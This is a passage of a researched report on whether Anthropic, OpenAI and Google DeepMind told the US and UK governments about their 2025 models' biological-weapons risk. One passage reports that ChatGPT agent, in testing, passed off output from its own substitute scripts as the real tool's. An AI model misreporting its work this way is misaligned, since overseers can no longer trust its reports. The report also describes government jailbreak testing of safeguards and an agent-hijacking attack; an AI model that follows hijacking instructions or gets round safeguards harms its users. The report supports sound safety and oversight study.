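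Another passage suggests that Anthropic shared its assessment earlier. Anthropic keeps some of its CBRN limits and results out of the public system card because they are sensitive, but wrote that "we do share our complete assessment" with its red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners. These partners presumably include the institutes, which had evaluated the model before deployment. However, Anthropic was describing its general practice and gave no date for sharing the Opus 4 assessment.

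Both institutes also tested the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published almost four months after the launch, gives most of the details. The voluntary work began with consultations and grew into continuing access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Before releasing models such as Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, Anthropic had the institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the centre of ASL-3. These are separate language models that monitor what a user asks and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic fixed them or used them to strengthen the filters.

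To make this possible, Anthropic gave the testers much more than an ordinary user gets:

- versions of the models with full protection, with partial protection and with none
- details of how the safeguards worked and where they had known weaknesses
- safeguards reports, in which Anthropic argues that its protections are adequate
- the rules on which requests the filters should block
- the scores that the filters gave to each attempt

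Anthropic and the institutes were in daily contact during critical phases. Anthropic noted that the unprotected versions also let the testers benchmark the models' capabilities, so the institutes could have learned more about the danger itself from the work on safeguards.

Anthropic did not say in the September account that it had told either institute its conclusion about Opus 4, but the testers could hardly have missed it. The first ASL-3 filters dealt only with biological weapons, and the testers had the list of requests that the filters were supposed to block. If they also had the safeguards report for Opus 4 before release, they would have read something close to the conclusion. The public version, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), covers models that have crossed the CBRN threshold and models for which Anthropic has not ruled this out. But Anthropic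 did not specify which safeguards reports it gave to the institutes, or when.

Some staff at both institutes therefore very likely knew before 22 May that Anthropic was worried about Opus 4's biological risks. It is less certain that they knew exactly what Anthropic had decided, and Anthropic's accounts do not show whether anyone told more senior officials.

### Nuclear and chemical testing

Anthropic had closer government help with nuclear and chemical risks than it is publicly known to have had with biological risks. Since February 2024 it has had a formal partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency evaluates the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic runs no such tests of its own. To protect classified information, the agency gives Anthropic only general guidance and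 high-level measurements.

In this field, the government therefore knew more about Claude than Anthropic did. The partnership gave Anthropic a regular contact in an agency that could have received a notice under its policy, but it is not evidence that anyone at the Department of Energy knew about the planning trial or the virology tasks.

Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 either. It relied partly on analysis by the US and British institutes, which is probably some of the CBRN testing described in section 7.5. Biology was the area where Anthropic did most of the work itself, with contractors' help, so it was also where officials depended most on what the company chose to share.

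### Whether the promise to notify applied

Anthropic had promised to notify a US government entity if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. Whether the promise covered Opus 4 depends on what "requires" means, and Anthropic used the word inconsistently.

In its release-day report on activating the protections, Anthropic wrote that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required" for Opus 4. That statement fits its earlier plan to protect its next most advanced model in any case, partly to get practice, because a company can adopt a protection early without having found that it needs it. A footnote in Anthropic's policy gives this argument some support, because it describes cases where the company cannot rule out a risk and so will "choose to implement" the safeguards. That wording sounds more like discretion than a requirement.

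The opposing argument is stronger. Under section 3.3 of the policy, a model counts as having crossed the threshold if testing can't rule that out, and Anthropic's comprehensive tests of Opus 4 had not ruled it out. The policy's glossary is even clearer. It defines ASL-3 as the safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate", so Opus 4 required ASL-3 whether or not it had actually crossed the threshold.

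Anthropic also used "required" this way in the system card, where the section on its tests opens with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard" (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). The heading is limited evidence, since Sonnet 4 has an identical one for ASL-2, and by August Anthropic had changed the wording to "applied" for Opus 4.1. But elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive had made "the ultimate determination on the required ASL Standards". That is hard to reconcile with the statement that Anthropic had not determined whether ASL-3 was required.

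The two statements are consistent if Anthropic meant that it did not yet know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Its policy required ASL-3 whether or not it had, so the promise to notify very probably applied. This reading also better explains the promise, since a government would lose much of the benefit of being notified if it heard only after the uncertainty was resolved.

Anthropic could still have taken the narrower view without breaking its rules, because its own officers settle ambiguities in the policy. The policy also commits Anthropic to try to clear up any such ambiguity in the next version. That version did not appear until February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

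### Whether Anthropic gave notice

Anthropic's main publications about the decision do not record a formal notice to the US government. There is none in the main text of the activation report or the safeguards report, in the system card's account of the decision and the weapons tests, or in the September article about the two institutes. The safeguards report mentions tests by "external partners" but does not name them.

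Anthropic's policy updates page and its transparency hub would also have been natural places to report a notice later. The updates page has no entries between 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, and 10 February 2026, and none of the later entries mentions a notice about Opus 4. The transparency hub, as updated in July 2026, lists UK AISI and CAISI among the organisations that have independently tested Anthropic's models, which describes testing access rather than a notice.

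This silence is only weak evidence that Anthropic did not notify the government. Its promise to do so did not include telling the public afterward. A short message to an official would have been enough, and companies do not usually publish such messages.

The lack of any admission also does not show that Anthropic kept the promise. Anthropic has sometimes reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed on the same page that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. A similar review of 2025 that did not mention the notice clause would be mildly reassuring, but the page has no such review for the period after the release of Opus 4.

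An outside reviewer may have checked whether Anthropic sent the notice. Anthropic committed to commissioning a review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The promise to notify is a procedural commitment, and a reviewer could check it by asking to see the message. Anthropic did not promise to publish these reviews in full, and the updates page gives no results from one covering May 2025. A statement about the notice could also appear in a review published elsewhere, in testimony to Congress, in a press interview or in an archived version of the transparency hub.

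Anthropic may also have met the commitment without sending anything it called a notice, because the clause did not specify the form or timing. If Anthropic sent the US institute the capabilities report, even after the launch, and the report included the conclusion that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3, then it told the US government what it had promised to. This is probably the most likely way Anthropic kept its word, but Anthropic said only that it would send the report, and did not confirm in its September account that it had.

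The clause covered only the US government, so Anthropic had no equivalent duty to tell British officials. But UK AISI seems to have had much the same access as its American counterpart. Anthropic named both institutes as joint testers and recipients of the report, and described their work on the safeguards in the same terms.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, again under ASL-3 as a precaution, and treated it as a small improvement on Opus 4. The company's policy requires a full assessment only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. That means either a gain equivalent to at least four times the computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests. It held no trials with people.

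It also "did not conduct new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners" and pointed readers to the institutes' earlier work on Opus 4. This seems to conflict with the September article, in which Anthropic wrote that both institutes had tested safeguards on models like Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Both statements can be true if the first is about the model's dangerous abilities and the second is about the filters around it. In that case, the institutes tested the filters again in August but relied on their May findings for the model itself.

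When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, it attributed the ASL-3 protections to the model's "demonstrated capabilities" and no longer presented them as a precaution. The model scored 0.845 and 0.912 on the two virology tasks. Both scores were above the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in, whereas only one of Opus 4's had been.

Anthropic also described government testing in biology more specifically for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4, for which it had mentioned only CBRN testing in general. It listed a separate exercise called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI", which examined whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and creative ideas for biological threats. CAISI was therefore helping to test the model against the next threshold up. Anthropic concluded that red-teaming by various third parties had shown some increase in risk, but not enough to require additional protections.

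There is good reason to involve a government at this level. The next threshold concerns whether a model could raise a moderately resourced state weapons programme to the standard of the best. Anthropic wrote that it had a limited understanding of such programmes, partly because it could not access the relevant information. It judged Opus 4.5 to be below the threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

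## ChatGPT agent: OpenAI's first model treated as High biological capability

On 18 June 2025, four weeks before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. Government officials could have learned from this public announcement that such a model was coming. UK AISI had been trying to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May, and CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent before its release. OpenAI has described much of this work, but its main accounts do not mention telling either government that ChatGPT agent would be the first model it treated as High capability in biology.

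### The warning in June

OpenAI made its forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) without naming a model or giving a date. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors" of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, to reach High. He was mainly worried that people without a background in biology could use these models to copy threats that experts already understood, and was less concerned about entirely new threats.

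OpenAI also said it was "continuing to partner closely" with CAISI and UK AISI, and that it had worked with the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI could be used in laboratory work. It planned a biodefence summit for July with government researchers and nongovernmental organisations. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, told Axios that the company wanted to do more with the national laboratories and the government generally.

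These statements show that OpenAI had people in government to talk to, but they don't show what it told them. The only way of sharing test findings that OpenAI described in the June post was publishing them in system cards. The forecast gave officials a good reason to ask OpenAI for more information, but it was much less useful to them than formal notice would have been, because it included no test results and didn't identify the model.

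In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI said it had held a biodefence workshop "earlier this month" with experts from government, national laboratories, academia and nongovernmental organisations. Government specialists therefore met with OpenAI at most 16 days before it announced that it was treating the model as High capability. They seem to have mostly discussed how OpenAI's models could help biodefence. Some of the time was also spent on reducing the risk of misuse, according to *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran's commentary for the security nonprofit NTI. Neither account mentions a briefing on ChatGPT agent.

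### The decision in July

ChatGPT agent could run code and combined two earlier OpenAI products, one that researched questions across many web pages and one that operated websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as High biological capability on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. The company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition, but took this step in case a series of small gains had put it over the threshold.

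This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is, and OpenAI did not say what scores would put a model above or below it. Anthropic had at least published limits for several of its tests of Claude Opus 4, such as an uplift of 2.8 in the planning trial. Outsiders can see that ChatGPT agent's scores rose slightly on some tests, but not how close they came to a limit.

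Two OpenAI employees explained the decision publicly, and both sounded somewhat more worried than the system card's wording suggests. Keren Gu, a safety researcher, wrote that a model is High if, before any safety controls, it could significantly lower the barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain", in a post quoted in the commentary *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. Under that definition, OpenAI could classify ChatGPT agent as High without treating it as an exception or a precaution, because the definition already allows for uncertainty. Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called the risk "very real" in a post quoted by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. He could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply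 irresponsible".

Barak also explained why OpenAI was less willing to wait for proof in biology than it might be in other fields. Materials for a nuclear weapon are very hard to get, but they are less of an obstacle for a biological weapon, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought ChatGPT agent without safeguards could supply some of the missing knowledge.

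### The evidence behind the label

For its main capability tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of the model and let it browse the web. Browsing made the results harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer online can score well without solving the problem. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43% at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. When OpenAI did more to remove answers o3 could have looked up, o3's score fell below the median expert's.

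| Test | Comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Human average of 40% | Above average, but no better than earlier models |
| 108 faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the best of the models tested |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two, like the other models tested |
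| SecureBio's 15 hard virology questions | o3 usually fails | Failed, like o3 |
| SecureBio's 10 literature-search questions | o3 averages 1.5 right | 4 right |
| Signature Science's scenarios for designing new threats | "Critical" risk | Not reached |

The clearest improvement was on the literature-search questions. SecureBio chose ten from its World-Class Biology test, which covers expertise that only a few scientists have. Each answer was in a single publication or had to be pieced together from several, and o3 usually got the questions wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

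Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the gain. If ChatGPT agent had only o3's average 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still get four or more right about one time in 20. The gain is therefore probably real, but the choice of questions exaggerates it, because o3 usually gets these questions wrong and the long searches they require favour a model built for searching.

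Eight SecureBio staff tested the model, and their overall view fits this result. They found it more capable than o3 on tasks that depended heavily on finding and combining sources, and roughly as capable on tasks where this mattered little. They thought the ability to find and combine sources would be particularly useful to someone with malicious intent.

The tests may also have understated what the model could do. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on two sets of questions about handling pathogens and general molecular biology, but during testing it had apparently stopped doing long chains of searches and begun answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. In another task, it failed to install a biological design tool, wrote its own substitute scripts, and presented their output as the real tool's. This behavior limits the model's usefulness to an attacker, but a government would not want to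 rely on it as a safeguard.

OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist at retrieving information and troubleshooting, but did worse at tasks that required operating tools, possibly because of technical glitches.

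The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, but mainly for graduate students and for researchers from other fields with laboratory experience, who know more than the novices in OpenAI's threshold. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. They were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI partly allowed for uplift to more knowledgeable users by also designing its safeguards against experts who wanted help with known biological threats, though novices remained the formal basis for the High label.

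The only study with novices, in which the contractors took quizzes on abrin and anthrax, did not find a large effect. Their average score on abrin was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a gap of 0.6 standard deviations, which is large, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

The study is also weak evidence about the classification because at least some of the product's safeguards were presumably running. The contractors used a pre-release version, and OpenAI reported the results as a test of its safeguards. The result is fairly reassuring about what a novice could get from the product as released, but it shows much less about what the model could do without safeguards, which is what the High label is about.

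The tests support OpenAI's claim of a small improvement over o3, but they do not explain why o3 itself was below the threshold. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review on the AI Lab Watch blog a week after the launch, pointed out that o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and argued that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 did not provide meaningful uplift. This criticism is fair. If o3 was already dangerous, a government official who was waiting for the High label would have learned of the danger three months after o3 came out in April.

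### UK AISI's work from May to August

UK AISI's testing is the best-documented government contact over ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published on 12 September, gives the fullest account. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting with OpenAI's team roughly once a week.

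OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, ran automated monitors that checked conversations about biology and blocked harmful answers, and banned users who kept trying. UK AISI looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get past these safeguards for many different requests.

OpenAI gave the testers much more than an ordinary user would have:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
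- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the option of having some protections switched off, so that they could test others separately

This access made weaknesses easier to find than they would have been for a real attacker, whom OpenAI might also have banned before they finished. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the whole period. The system card, which covers only the period before ChatGPT agent's launch, reports seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, all of which OpenAI said it had patched. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end of the most intensive phase an attacker developing a universal jailbreak would probably have triggered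 enough warnings to be banned.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) confirmed part of this in a short statement, writing that both Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It gave no dates and did not mention the High classification.

UK AISI could have used the models with guardrails removed to learn what ChatGPT agent was capable of, as well as how well its protections worked. However, OpenAI did not say whether these models included a version of ChatGPT agent, and it described the purpose of the work as finding ways past the safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic had explicitly said that both institutes assessed Claude Opus 4 for catastrophic risks before its release.

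### CAISI's work and an inconsistency in the record

CAISI's role is harder to establish. OpenAI named both institutes in the system card as testers of its biological safeguards, and Gu wrote much the same on launch day. But the system card describes results only for UK AISI, and OpenAI's September account describes the biological work as a collaboration with UK AISI alone.

The CAISI testing that OpenAI described in September concerned computer security. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over an AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where they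 had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This security research was impressive, but it had nothing to do with biological weapons, and the attack came after the public announcement. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the American institute's notice about the work, also discusses security and does not mention biology.

Both versions of CAISI's role could be true if CAISI had access for biological testing but did little with it, or if it did the testing and OpenAI chose not to describe the results. The launch-day statements are specific enough that CAISI probably did receive this access. However, both statements came from OpenAI on the same day, so they do not independently confirm each other, and access alone is little evidence of how much the testers learned.

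CAISI may also have had its own evidence about the danger. OpenAI wrote in September that it had worked with the institute "for more than a year" to evaluate its models' capabilities in several fields, including chemistry and biology. If those evaluations covered ChatGPT agent before its release, CAISI would have depended much less on OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI did not specify which models they covered, but its 2024 agreement with the institute allowed for evaluations before release.

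### Whether the testers knew about the classification

UK AISI's testers had OpenAI's internal policy guidance, so they knew what kinds of biological help the company wanted to block. From 18 June they could also read that OpenAI expected a model to reach High biological capability soon and was preparing safeguards for it. If they were by then testing those safeguards in early versions of ChatGPT agent, they could easily have guessed which model OpenAI meant.

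The weekly meetings make this more likely. The teams were discussing specific weaknesses and fixes right up to the launch, and OpenAI's framework required adequate safeguards before a High model could be released. Someone at OpenAI probably explained in early July why the fixes were urgent.

The biggest weakness in this argument is that OpenAI used similar safeguards on models it did not consider High. In June, OpenAI wrote that it had already put early versions of the safeguards on many of its models, including o3, which it still placed below the High threshold. UK AISI's first rounds of testing ran on o3, so a tester attacking its biological safeguards in May could not have concluded from the safeguards alone that any model had reached High or was about to.

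OpenAI also described its work with UK AISI as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch, so it is less informative about ChatGPT agent than a test commissioned for that model would be.

OpenAI has published the date it announced the High classification, but the system card also does not give the date the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. If the group decided in June, OpenAI had several weeks to tell the institutes before the launch. If it decided in the last days before the launch, the testers may have known that High was likely before there was any decision for OpenAI to report.

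Some people at UK AISI therefore likely expected the classification before 17 July, and OpenAI quite possibly told them about it. The same is plausible for CAISI, but the evidence is weaker because little is public about its biological testing. Neither possibility amounts to formal notice. A tester who infers that a model is probably High has no official statement to pass on to a minister or the White House, and may not feel free to share a guess based on a company's confidential material.

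OpenAI had not promised to notify either government, so it would not have broken any commitment in its framework if it had not told the institutes about the model's High classification. In the system card, it said it might contact the authorities about biological weapons in extreme cases of misuse by individual users, but it described no equivalent step for a model it was treating as High.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches biodefense program* reported that OpenAI said it had briefed the White House on a later programme, which gives trusted developers access to one of its models for biodefence. OpenAI did not publicise a similar briefing on ChatGPT agent, which is slight evidence that there wasn't one. But a company has more to gain from publicising a briefing about a new biodefence programme than one about the risks of a product it is about to sell, so a private conversation about the classification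 could easily have gone unreported.

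## GPT-5: the same classification for a mass-market model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and again applied the High label in biology and chemistry as a precaution. There is much better evidence of what governments knew about GPT-5 than about ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that CAISI and UK AISI had early access to the model and tested its biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. But OpenAI published very little about what they found, and its system card does not mention telling either institute about the classification.

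### Which models the label covered

GPT-5 is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI applied the High label to gpt-5-thinking, including when it runs in a "pro" setting that uses extra computing power to make several attempts in parallel.

The status of the smaller models is less clear. OpenAI put gpt-5-thinking-mini behind the same biological safeguards and monitored all of its traffic, but did not separately say whether it considered that model High. It did not list gpt-5-main or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, among the models it monitored in this way. A notice to a government that named only "GPT-5" would therefore have been imprecise.

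### Biological results close to o3's

The test results for gpt-5-thinking gave OpenAI less reason to apply the High label than ChatGPT agent's results had. On most tests, gpt-5-thinking roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High threshold, whereas ChatGPT agent was clearly better than o3 at finding and combining sources.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Above the human average of 40% (easier version) | Above the median expert's 22.1% (harder version) |
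| 108 faulty laboratory protocols | Best model tested, but below the median expert's 42% | Below ChatGPT agent |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | Between the 80th-percentile expert (63%) and the expert consensus (80%) | In the same range, but below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Not in its system card | Best model tested, one point above o3 |
| SecureBio's overall view | Like o3, but better at tasks that depend on searching | Broadly similar to o3 |

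The two virology results are not comparable because in July each model had to pick one answer per question, whereas in August it had to identify all the correct ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows that the older models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier, single-answer version but 35% and 44% respectively on the harder one. An official who had only the published scores could easily have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model, or missed a real improvement.

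In TroubleshootingBench, a new test, the model had to find the mistake that had spoiled an experiment. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used in the laboratory and three questions about each. The protocols were not available online, so the test depended more on practical knowledge than on searching. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. This was a clearer standard than it had given for most of its tests, but only 12 experts took this one, so the threshold depends heavily on the scores of two or three people.

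gpt-5-thinking and o3 performed similarly on SecureBio's tests. On the virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%, while human experts averaged 22.6% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. On handling human pathogens, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% and o3 scored 58.3%. On World-Class Biology, gpt-5-thinking scored higher, with 47.6% to o3's 44.1%. With the usual refusals removed, gpt-5-thinking did somewhat better than o3 on a DNA design task that included evading screening, and somewhat worse at automating laboratory work.

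SecureBio also tested xAI's Grok 4, which scored 51.4% on the pathogen test. It beat gpt-5-thinking on general molecular biology but trailed it by about ten points on World-Class Biology. A government that relied on OpenAI's labels would have learned that gpt-5-thinking was High and o3 was not, even though their scores were nearly the same, and would have learned nothing about Grok 4.

OpenAI applied the label mainly to prepare for stronger versions, so the label was good evidence of how OpenAI intended to treat its models from then on, but fairly weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous than its predecessors.

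### What OpenAI wrote about government testing

In its two-paragraph account of the government testing, OpenAI says that both institutes evaluated the model's "cyber and biological and chemical capabilities, as well as safeguards". In the equivalent passage about ChatGPT agent, it had described only attacks on the safeguards, using queries that OpenAI supplied.

OpenAI gave no dates for this testing, but it published the card on release day and described the evaluations in the past tense, so at least some of the testing took place before the public could use GPT-5. SecureBio tested versions of the model dated 13 July and 26 July, so a version suitable for outside testing existed at least 25 days before the launch. If the institutes received the model at about the same time, they had at most a few weeks with it before the release.

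That may have been too late for some purposes. METR, which spent three weeks testing whether gpt-5-thinking could act dangerously on its own, said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to respond would already have passed. The risks it was studying can also arise before release, when a company uses a model internally or someone steals the weights. The point about theft also applies to biological risk, though METR was not writing about biology.

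OpenAI reported no findings from either institute about the model's biological capabilities, so its account does not show whether they agreed with the High label. It reported nothing from CAISI's testing, and the only UK AISI results it described came from the institute's safeguards team, which had been working on OpenAI's biological protections since May. The team found several ways to make gpt-5-thinking answer dangerous requests without making it less capable. OpenAI's monitors flagged most of these answers, but one attack got past every layer of protection.

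OpenAI was still fixing that vulnerability when it published the card. It argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered numerous warnings and eventually been banned. That argument is reasonable for an ordinary account, but OpenAI still released a model it was treating as High with a known way around all its defences. UK AISI had found the attack, so some British officials knew about a specific weakness in GPT-5's biological safeguards before the public did. This is one of the clearest examples of private government knowledge in the four releases, though it concerns the safeguards rather than the classification.

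OpenAI wrote this account itself, and the institutes have added little to it. In September both NIST and UK AISI referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. OpenAI's post mentions GPT-5 in connection with UK AISI's work on safeguards, but not in connection with CAISI's biological evaluations. The only evidence that CAISI tested gpt-5-thinking's biological capabilities is therefore one sentence in the system card. That sentence is very likely true, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a federal agency's work and the agency could easily have contradicted it. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have confirmed it in any detail.

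### The updated agreement with CAISI

OpenAI gave CAISI access to gpt-5-thinking under what it called a "newly signed, updated agreement", which presumably revised the memorandum of August 2024. OpenAI said the new agreement enabled scientific collaboration and evaluations before and after deployment. NIST had described the old one in similar terms, so it is hard to tell what changed.

Four days after the launch, OpenAI's policy chief told California's governor that the company had "formally committed" to working with CAISI on evaluations of its models' "national security-related capabilities" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). In September OpenAI called the same relationship voluntary. The two descriptions are compatible, since a company can choose to make a formal commitment, but Lehane had a reason to make it sound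 substantial, because he was asking California to treat companies with such agreements as complying with the state's own requirements.

Neither description includes a duty to tell CAISI when a model reaches High. Such a duty would have strengthened Lehane's case that state rules were unnecessary, so his failure to mention one is slight evidence that the agreement contained none.

Later statements confirm that the agreements changed but do not give a date. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) states that CAISI's earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of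 understanding). Either statement could refer to the agreement of summer 2025 or to a later revision.

NIST also said that evaluators from across government could take part in CAISI's tests, and that the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies, regularly provided feedback. If this was already happening in August 2025, people outside the Department of Commerce may have known about GPT-5's biological capabilities.

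### How the evidence compares with ChatGPT agent

| What OpenAI's system card reports | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for both institutes | Yes | Yes |
| Government tests of biological safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Government tests of biological capability | Not mentioned | Yes, by both |
| Findings from CAISI | None | None |
| Findings from UK AISI | Seven universal attacks, all patched | Several jailbreaks, one not yet patched |
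| Formal notice of the High label | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

US government testing of biological capability is documented for gpt-5-thinking, the second model that OpenAI treated as High, but not for ChatGPT agent, the first. By 7 August, CAISI had its own basis for judging how dangerous gpt-5-thinking might be. The July card does not show that it had one for ChatGPT agent.

CAISI may still have tested ChatGPT agent's biological capabilities as part of its longer-running work with OpenAI. The new agreement may have led to broader testing in August, or OpenAI may have described similar testing more fully. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the July passage was about attacks on safeguards and a capability test would have been easy to leave out.

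The institutes were also better placed to guess the classification in August. OpenAI had said publicly on 17 July that it was treating ChatGPT agent as High, so a tester who then received its next major reasoning model, with questions about biology to investigate, would probably have expected the same label. OpenAI may well have told the institutes outright, but its system card mentions only testing access. It does not mention giving either institute OpenAI's own test results, whereas Anthropic had written that both would receive its capabilities report on Claude Opus 4.

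### What the second label told a government

OpenAI's second High classification, in August, applied to GPT-5's reasoning model, which ChatGPT's router would select whenever a question seemed hard enough. Governments then had to assume that the general public would routinely use models with this classification. In July, an official could still have seen High capability as a problem with one unusual product, whose clearest biological gains came from searching.

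GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their own products. This makes misuse harder to trace, because a dangerous request may come from the developer or from one of the developer's customers, and OpenAI may not be able to tell which. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user, so that it could block one person without cutting off a whole company. The identifier was optional at first, but OpenAI said it would recommend it to developers whose traffic repeatedly included harmful biological requests, and might revoke their access if they refused to use it.

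To test this route, OpenAI gave 19 people with doctorates in biological fields ten days to attack the model through the API. They spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced information that OpenAI considered specific enough to help develop a weapon. OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked all three. The results are encouraging, but ten days is shorter than the weeks or months OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

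These details would have been more useful than the label to an official responsible for biosecurity, who would want to know how many companies could build on the model, whether OpenAI could identify those companies' users, and which attacks still worked. OpenAI published some of this on the day of release, when it was also required to notify the European Commission under EU rules that had taken effect five days earlier.

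Gpt-5-thinking was about as capable as its predecessor, o3, and somewhat better protected. In side-by-side tests on biological weapons questions, specialists judged its answers safer than o3's 60% of the time.

### OpenAI's later models in 2025

The High label soon became routine. OpenAI also applied it to GPT-5.1's reasoning model, to the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and to GPT-5.2 in December. Including ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, at least five releases received the label in under five months. In December, OpenAI still wrote that its models "remain on the cusp", almost exactly what it had written about gpt-5-thinking in August.

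There is less evidence that reports of government biological testing also became routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) mentions no government tester in its description of five biological tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, does not mention either institute where it explains the High label. These omissions are weak evidence that the testing stopped, because the August card described the institutes' work separately, under safeguards. The updated agreement also allowed for continued testing, and the later models used largely the same protections, so OpenAI may have seen little need to describe the testing again.

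Because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same classification as GPT-5, an official who received only the label would also have missed changes that a government might have cared about. The newer model scored 77% on the test of unwritten laboratory know-how, the highest of the models compared and only three points below the expert consensus.

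## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: Google DeepMind reports an early warning

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025 and reported that the model had triggered the company's alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1. It had not yet decided whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself, and by November it had concluded that the model had not. As the company read its own framework, it had nothing to report to a government in August. Its main publications do not show that either government tested Deep Think before release or heard about the alert before the public did. There is therefore less evidence that governments knew about the alert for this release than there is of government knowledge for the other three.

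Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google offered it only to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and limited their daily requests, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Far fewer people could use it than GPT-5, which came out six days later.

### How the alert works

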